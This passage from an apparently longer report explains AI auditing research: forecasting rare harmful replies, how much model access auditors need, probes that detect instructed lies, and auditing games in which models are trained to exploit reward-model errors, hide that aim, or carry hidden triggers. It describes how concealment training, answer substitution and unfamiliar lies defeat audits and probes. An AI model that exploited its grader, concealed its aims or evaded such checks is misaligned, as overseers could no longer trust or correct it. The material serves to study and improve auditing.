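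2. *Fit a line to the ten largest probabilities.* The researchers convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

   ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

   Ordinary least squares gives a, which is negative, and b.

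3. *Extend the line.* The worst of n queries should lie near the point where the share is 1/n. Its score is therefore ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and its probability is exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A simplified example fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has a 10⁻⁴ probability of causing the failure and the most dangerous has a 10⁻³ probability. Queries as dangerous as the top one are ten times rarer, and the exponent, ignoring its minus sign, falls from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its size. Under the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 49. Over 100,000 queries, the developer should therefore expect one about 20 times as dangerous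 as any in the test.

Weak queries can also add up. If every query has its own probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, 100,000 independent queries have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. An attacker with enough attempts will therefore probably succeed even if no single query works reliably.

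### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with measurements on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large errors were probably in forecasts of tiny probabilities, since the forecast and measured probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average.

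An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it reassures the developer. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the test contained no highly dangerous queries, the method's forecasts of how common they would be were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's were wrong by a factor of thousands.

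The researchers also tested the more compute-intensive method, sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries. In some cases, every test query had less than a 50% chance of causing a failure, but a later query exceeded 50%. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. Separately, the researchers forecast how many operator instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, and the researchers caution that such answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

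Sampling costs so much because rare replies seldom turn up. If a query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples will contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way around this called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's activations to make harmful replies common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful reply a weight:

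weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the original rate. The paper reports estimating rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method lets the first step of the forecast use fewer samples, but it requires white-box access and does not make the queries resemble real ones.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The line depends on only ten points, so a different set of test queries could give a different forecast, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. The forecasts have no margins of error. They extend at most about 1,000 times beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million daily uses requires a factor of 100,000. The researchers also always drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source,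 whereas real attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build software for aircraft faced this problem decades earlier. Their most quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

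Butler and Finelli also examined whether failure rates measured in testing can be extrapolated to much lower ones. In one experiment, testers removed bugs from a program one at a time and recorded the failure rate after each repair. The rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. A line through these rates predicted that the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to think that a model accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at very low ones, and no experiment of feasible length could check this.

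Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from a different direction. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, if testing is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. The paper also considers other evidence, such as a good record for the company's development methods, and finds that it supports a stronger claim, but usually one that is still several orders of magnitude short of a billion hours.

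These calculations use only whether each test succeeded or failed. Jones and colleagues also measure near misses, so their forecasts can go beyond 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini thought ordinary software gave no such warning, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress. But going beyond 3/n depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that assumption. The experiments support it for tens of thousands of queries, but only a test on the scale of real use could check it at 100 million.

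The older work also gives developers reason to doubt that a model and the filter behind it will fail independently. Suppose the model answers 1 in 1,000 harmful prompts and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers. If the failures are independent, one harmful prompt in a million gets an answer through. But if half of the model's harmful answers are in a code the filter can't read, the rate is about 1 in 2,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

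Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the grader had become more important. The same is probably true of language models. A large developer could afford to run 3 million prompts, but it would struggle to show that its grader had judged all the replies correctly.

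### Measuring after release

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that the expensive analyses used to show that accidents are improbable enough to authorise a system are "so often wrong". One response is to keep measuring on real inputs once the system is in use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose that auditors write each requirement as a measurable limit, continuously estimate the risk that the system is exceeding it, and trigger an intervention when that risk gets too high. Their position paper reports no experiments.

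An operator might check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. After 30 days without a failure in an unchanged system, it would have 90,000 trials and an upper bound of 1 in 30,000 on the failure rate. Repeating the check makes false alarms more likely. If each day's check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend building on statistical methods for sequential decisions, which can account for repeated checks.

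They also describe obstacles that better statistics won't remove. The true outcome may be unknown for months, users change how they behave, and nobody has defined "safe" as precisely as the four-fifths rule sets a threshold for selection ratios. They cite the dispute over COMPAS as an example of the trouble an unsettled criterion causes.

Monitoring also detects a failure only after it happens. That is acceptable when a chatbot sometimes gives a wrong opening time, but not when it might help somebody make a weapon. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which could warn an operator before the first failure.

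### Why a low rate is not an absence

The bound 3/n is never zero, so no number of clean trials shows that a system *cannot* fail. A very low failure rate also does not rule out failures that someone can trigger at will. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a request contains one particular ten-digit number. Ordinary users almost never type that number, so the developer could truthfully claim a failure rate below 1 in a billion, yet anyone who knows the number can trigger the behaviour every time. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, and so would the forecast, because without the number even the ten most dangerous test queries might show no sign of it.

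An auditor can search for such triggers instead of sampling at random, but Jones and colleagues point out that an auditor who finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between evidence that a program has no faults, which comes from how its makers built and verified it, and evidence of how often it fails, which comes from running it. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model lacks a given tendency, so running it can support only a claim about how often the tendency appears.

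### Verdict on clean tests and forecasts

| Kind of claim | Clean test of 3,000 prompts | Forecast by Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Not examined | Not examined |
| Behaviour | Established for the prompts tried, if the grader was right | Established for the queries measured, though mostly for chosen sentences and keywords, not for full instructions |
| Frequency | Established only as a rate below about 1 in 1,000, if all four conditions hold | Usually within a factor of ten for the worst query, up to 90,000 queries from the same source; open at the scale of real use, because nobody has tested the extrapolation there |
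| Cause | Not examined | Not examined |
| Absence | Unsupported, because a rate below the bound can still be above zero and a hidden trigger may never come up | Unsupported where no harmful reply appeared; refuted where sampling produced one |

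## An experiment on how much access auditors need

An auditor can count the failures in 3,000 replies with access only to the replies, but the importance-sampling method for rarer failures requires her to alter the model's activations. Auditors want this deeper access, and companies resist it to protect trade secrets and private data. Until recently, both sides relied mostly on argument. In 2026 researchers measured how much extra access improved three kinds of audit, and the improvement differed for each.

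### The case for looking inside the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors learn too little from inputs and outputs alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they will miss unusual failures, such as the insecure code that a model writes in response to one ten-digit number.

An auditor who has a model's weights can compute the *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. Instead of guessing, she can have a program follow the gradient step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots such as GPT-4 this way, using the internals of a public model, and found that the attacks also worked on the closed one.

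White-box access also lets an auditor briefly retrain the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge may remain. Researchers have almost entirely undone such training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may therefore still be dangerous if someone steals its weights.

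Activations could even provide some evidence that a system doesn't do something. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, she can compare answers only for the questions she thinks of. If none of the classifiers she tried could tell from the chatbot's activations which kind of user it was answering, she would have better evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers on other questions either, though the strength of that evidence would depend on how good the classifiers were.

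Casper and colleagues also want outside-the-box access, including help from the developer's engineers. METR, which evaluates AI models, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can address the risk of leaks by letting auditors study a model without taking the weights away. A developer could run the auditors' analyses on its own servers through a software interface, or let them work in a secure room on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure, since auditors could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate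 values.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. They argue that only the trained model provides definite evidence about the system people will use.

Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave five times as much weight to emoji reactions as to likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who read the training procedure might have questioned this weighting, but she could not have worked out from the procedure which posts the finished system would show.

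The least intrusive way to examine the trained model is to query it. This black-box access reveals no code or weights, and an auditor can use the same test on two companies' models, or on one model before and after a redesign. She can also test situations that haven't arisen yet. Deeper access could help competitors or attackers, and the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret. Some laws explicitly protect such secrets. Under California's privacy act, for example, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to reveal them. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

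Cen and Alur think auditors sometimes need more than black-box access, and they propose treating an audit as a statistical test to find out when. The auditor chooses a presumption, such as "the model complies with the law", and rejects it only if her evidence would be unlikely were the presumption true. If the evidence could not lead her to reject this presumption even when the model breaks the law, she needs more information. The presumption also affects what the company will share. If the law presumes compliance, the company gains by sharing as little as possible, but if the law presumes a violation, the company has to supply the evidence to clear itself.

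By this standard, auditors can probably calculate the impact ratios in New York's hiring law with only black-box access and a suitable set of applicants. Checking whether a model has "forgotten" someone's data may require more. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

Each side therefore accepts much of the other's argument. They differ mainly on how much deeper access adds for a given question, but also on whether an auditor can trust the answers she gets. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's output on them without fixing the fault.

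### Probes, AUROC and level curves

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested both of these points in an experiment that varied three resources at once: the auditor's access to the model, the amount of data she can collect by querying it, and her computing power.

A *probe* represented the auditor. A probe is a small neural network that takes information from the audited model and learns from labelled examples to estimate something about that model, such as whether a reply is a lie. The number of weights in the probe measured computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's outputs. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind each output. Higher levels added the activations of the *hidden layers*, the layers between input and output (like h₁ and h₂ in the signature network), starting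 with the one nearest the output.

For the two detection tasks, Goyal and colleagues used *AUROC*, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect probe gives 1.00. ProPublica's figure of 63.6% for COMPAS is the same measure, applied to pairs of defendants.

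The researchers trained probes with every combination of the three resources and drew *level curves* through the results, each connecting combinations that give equally good audits. If an audit with many queries and little access lies on the same curve as one with few queries and deep access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

An auditor cannot use this method to decide in advance how much access to ask for on a new model, because drawing the curves requires full access and knowing the right answers. The curves also show the best of 64 training runs for each combination, while a real auditor might train a probe only once and get a worse one. But an auditor with a better method than these probes could get better results with the same resources.

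### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the difference between the shares of men and women it accepts. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. To vary the gap widely, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. A probe estimated each classifier's gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries. The researchers then measured the probe's average error on classifiers it had not trained on.

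Increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 weights. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, and a large probe with 100 queries was quite accurate even when it received only the classifier's yes-or-no answers.

Access added little because the gap is a fact about outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. Her main difficulty is that she has only a sample of them. If a model accepts about half of each group and she sends n queries, half from each group, the typical sampling error of the measured gap is

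√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

The error is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Seeing the hidden layers does not remove it, although a probe that has learned how such classifiers usually behave may reduce it somewhat.

Computing power probably helped more because of how the probes were designed than because fairness audits need it. For 100 queries, a probe's input included every query and the distance between every pair of them, a total of 5,450 numbers, and the smaller probes had only one or two units per layer to process them. An auditor can instead count the acceptances in each group and subtract one group's acceptance rate from the other's, which takes very little computation.

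### Catching substituted answers

The fairness audit assumes that the reported answers are the model's real ones. An auditor might test a lender's model for bias by sending the lender an invented application. If the model rejects it, the lender could find a similar application that the model accepts and report that acceptance instead.

Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, the dishonest developer picked the most similar input with the opposite result and a score of similar strength, then reported the model's response to that input. A probe received one query and the reported response, and predicted whether they matched.

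When the response was only a yes or no, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or weights the probe had. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even full access therefore brought the average to only about 0.7, which is not reliable detection in a typical setting. About 100 queries per model were enough, and larger probes rarely helped.

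An auditor can't tell from a "yes" alone which application produced it. To know that the answer is wrong, she would have to know how the model treats the real application, which is what she is trying to find out. Activations do contain information about the application that produced them, especially in the layer nearest the input, so a probe can detect that they don't match the query.

The result of exactly 0.50 is also partly due to the artificial setup. Each query appeared once with the true answer and once with the opposite one, and each classifier had learned a different random rule, so neither answer was more plausible beforehand. Real lenders' models are more alike, so an auditor would be suspicious if a lender reported a refusal for someone with a high income and no missed payments.

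How much auditors gain from access depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite result and ignored the strength of its score. These inputs had scores close to zero, and a probe with access to the raw score could detect nearly all the substitutions. A more skilful developer might forge activations that fit the query. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it.

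An auditor may also avoid the problem without deeper access. She could query a public system as an ordinary customer, so the developer wouldn't know which answers to falsify. A zero-knowledge proof for each answer would rule out substitution, if the developer had enough computing power to generate it.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four language models with public weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". The model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. In one lying reply, the model claims that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and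 gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions. The researchers tested it on statements it had not trained on. These are the average AUROCs for the four models, using the largest probe:

| Information given to the probe | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
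| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.92) did better than a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts (0.90). Further layers added little. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and a simple linear formula did about as well as the best probe in almost every case.

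A probe given only the text received little more than a compressed count of the words used, with no facts about Kyrgyzstan to check them against. It could do better than chance only because lies and honest replies differ in their wording. The activations give a probe more information. The model computes them after processing the hidden instructions, so they can carry traces of those instructions into the reply. An auditor with an atlas could have caught the Bishkek lie by reading the reply, but the probes would be useful for statements she can't check, such as a model's claims about its own abilities.

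The models differed in whether more data could replace access, which the averages don't show. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with text and word probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.86, about the same as the 0.85 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, while 3,000 without hidden layers gave only 0.88.

### When the lies are of a different kind

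Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie. Some models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question from a user who had stated harmful intentions. Some answered such a question with a single letter, choosing a different answer from the one they chose in a neutral setting. Others described their character as the opposite of what they normally said it was.

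With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the single-letter lies, AUROC was no better than guessing, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. For Llama, the drop was smallest for the lies about character, where the hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie.

The pattern suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. More training data made this worse on average. With full access, the score on unfamiliar lies fell from 0.70 with 100 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, while the score on familiar lies kept rising. More access also lowered scores on the single-letter lies, where probes did best with text and word probabilities alone. The researchers suggest that the extra data and layers fitted the probes more closely to the kind of lie they were trained on.

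The 0.67 figure is probably a better guide to a real audit than the 0.99. To train a probe, an auditor needs examples she knows are lies, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. In a real audit, however, she is looking for lies the model tells without being instructed to.

Lies may also be much rarer in real use than in the training data, where 42% to 60% of the transcripts were lies, depending on the model. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 1 in 50 flagged replies would be lies.

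### What the results do to each side

Cen and Alur's view holds up well for selection rates and similar measures. Regulators who want to know whether a hiring tool favours one group would learn more by requiring enough test applicants than by demanding the tool's weights. But black-box results reflect the model only if the developer runs each query through it and reports the actual output. The substitution task shows that an auditor who sees only the answers may be unable to check this.

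The substitution and lie tasks support Casper and colleagues' view, since outputs alone gave much weaker evidence in both. But in the lie task, most of the gain came from a small amount of information. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the words of a reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. A developer could run that calculation on its own servers and send the auditor only those numbers, which would reveal far less than the weights. This weakens the trade-secret objection to sharing activations. Black-box access also carries risks for the company, since outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

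The experiment does not test the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for white-box access, because no probe used gradients or retrained the audited model. It also leaves out training data, internal documents and logs. The classifiers had five inputs and the largest language model had 72 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the most capable commercial systems.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over all three resources, so that a company that refuses to share activations might offer more queries instead. This might work for a model like Mistral, but for Qwen no number of transcripts in the tested range made up for a missing hidden layer. A regulator also could not set one standard from a single model, because with text alone and a probe of 2,000 weights, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Before accepting extra queries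 in place of activations, an auditor would need someone with full access to measure how well one substitutes for the other on that model, and the company that refuses to share activations may be the only one that can.

### Verdict on access

| Kind of claim | With outputs alone | With activations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Not examined | Not examined |
| Behaviour | Open whether a reported yes or no is the model's answer to the query; instructed lies partly detectable | Substitutions easier to detect, but not reliably; instructed lies detectable with one hidden layer, other lies much less so |
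| Frequency | A fairness gap can be established to a precision set by the number of queries, if the answers are genuine | Little improvement for the fairness gap; open how often a model lies in real use, because probes miss unfamiliar lies and may raise many false alarms |
| Cause | Not examined | Open, because a probe may respond to the instruction to lie and not to the lie |
| Absence | "The developer never substitutes answers" is unsupported | "The model never lies" is unsupported, because a probe that finds nothing may not recognise that kind of lie |

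## Whether auditors can find an objective planted in a language model

If auditors search a commercial language model for hidden aims and find none, nobody can check whether they missed one. In an *auditing game*, the answer is known because one group of researchers trains a model to have a particular fault, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, and three of their four teams found the fault. Other researchers have since had AI agents play similar games thousands of times. The agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault, so it is hard to say how well anyone would detect a fault that nobody planted.

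### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a second network, the *reward model*, to score replies as people would, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of learning to give better replies.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the researchers produced this fault on purpose in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They made up 52 errors that a reward model might make. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The training had three parts:

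1. They trained the model on documents, themselves written by a model, which described the 52 errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
3. They trained it never to give the reason for these habits, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Without this part, the model's replies readily stated that it wanted a high score.

The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 errors and held out five, to check whether it had learned a general aim or only 47 separate habits. The only link between chocolate omelettes and the other habits is the documents' claim that reward models score them highly. The trained model also exploited held-out errors, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. But a model that copied whatever its documents describe as high-scoring would pass the same check. Either explanation would account for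 all 52 habits, so the difference didn't affect the contest.

### Four teams and one hint

An information barrier separated the researchers who trained the model from the auditing teams. The teams first investigated the model freely. Each team then learned one of the 52 habits and had to submit that habit's root cause and a list of other bad behaviors with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the habits to errors in reward models and list the errors.

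Three of the four teams had the model and a representative sample of its training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The fourth team had only black-box access to the model and did not find the objective.

All the winning teams found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list or prompt the model for all its information about reward-model errors. The fourth team could see plenty of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, but these didn't point to reward models, and the model had been trained to give other reasons for them, such as depth of flavour.

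Goyal and colleagues left training data out of their experiment on access, but access to training data seems to have decided this contest. The evidence is weak, because there were only four teams and the losing team lacked the model's weights as well as the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, and adds that a small set of documents may not explain a fault in a real model.

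### What each technique contributed

The simplest way to search training data is *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The query "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" returned the documents about reward models. Using the chocolate omelette recipe as the query returned only recipes. Semantic search therefore works when the auditor can guess the subject of the documents, but a strange reply from the model doesn't always give enough information to do so.

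By talking with the model, the teams compiled their list of its habits and found a few hints about the cause. When asked to rate its own traits, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. Some auditors used *prefilling*, in which they wrote the beginning of the model's reply and the model continued it. When they began the reply with a private note about something the model must not mention, the continuation sometimes named reward models.

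In further work on the same model, the researchers had it write the user's messages as well as its own replies. The concealment training had covered only the replies. In one of these conversations, a user message the model wrote included a direct question about the hidden aim.

The third technique, the *sparse autoencoder*, requires white-box access. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of simpler lists:

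activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, that represents one *feature*. Each f measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input. The autoencoder is trained to match the activation while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so that only a few features describe any one input. People, or another model, then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. An activation from the middle of a recipe might break down into features for cooking, chocolate and polite replies.

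The fastest team gave the model a sentence about concerning behaviours and searched the active features until it found one for errors in reward models. The texts that most activated this feature included the documents explaining the planted objective. Semantic search with the same sentence did equally well, so similarity between the sentence and the documents could explain the team's success. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can extract knowledge the model had learned to conceal.

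The omelette is a better test because semantic search fails on it. Features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote that recipe. The researchers then switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The hospital study provided the same kind of causal evidence. Anthropic still concluded that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

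### Agents that play the game repeatedly

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an AI agent on the same model, with tools for conversation, data search and interpretability. The agent won the game in 13% of single runs. It tended to fix on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

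Pooling runs is hard in a real audit because nobody can tell which answer is right. If each run has an independent 13% chance of being right, ten runs will include at least one right answer 75% of the time, but the auditor still has to identify it. The 42% may also be too high for a new model, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. In one successful run that Anthropic published, the agent searched the training data for only a few turns, starting at turn 126, and was still testing the model on new subjects more than 600 turns later.

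Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it collected.

These agents could search the training data. In May 2026 the company reported some success without the data, using a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model reads an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training improves both copies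 together, and the researchers score them by

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means they are perfect. The paper's tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders found the planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress on the problem the fourth team could not solve, although most attempts still failed.

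The texts can also be wrong, because they are scored on how good the reconstruction is, not on whether they are true. One text for a line of verse about a carrot mentioned a white jacket that was not in the input. There is some evidence that the texts reflect what the model computes. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for a half-finished rhyme and altered the model's activations to match, the rhyme changed as predicted about half the time.

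### AuditBench

A test with a single planted aim cannot show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion weights, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russian interests, and consistent praise for anyone who works at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, once with transcripts that demonstrate it and once with documents that describe it.

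Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models to conceal the behaviours, using two methods. The milder one trained the model to imitate replies edited to hide the behaviour. The harsher one also penalised the original replies that had revealed it. Before concealment training, models that had learned the behaviour from documents disclosed it on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from transcripts did so on about 9%. After the harsher method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

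Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of concealing it gave four versions of each, or 56 models in total. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

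| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

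The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The white-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Under the harsher concealment training, agents with white-box tools did three to four percentage points worse than agents that only held conversations.

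How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, which had learned from transcripts and undergone the harsher concealment training, they succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool can make an audit worse by taking up an agent's limited effort. When the researchers altered the models' activations to make replies more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without the reports.

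Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, the agents never tried it.

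In some cases a tool clearly helped agents find the objective. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to particular laws. On the version trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, agents found this in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prefills written by the helper. For the models that praise Anthropic's staff, the helper had them write users' messages. In these messages the user often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agents knew what to test.

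Differences in set-up may explain why AuditBench seems to contradict the earlier finding that interpretability was key to winning the game. None of AuditBench's tools searched the training data, whereas the human teams had benefited from the sparse autoencoder when searching that data. A stronger agent might also make better use of noisy tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring is also lenient, because an agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, while a developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who reported ten faults, most of them imaginary.

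### Knowing that there is something to find

The players of these games know that the model has a fault, and the human teams were also told one of its symptoms. An auditor of a commercial model has neither advantage. She can also report a fault that isn't there, a mistake that most of the games do not test for.

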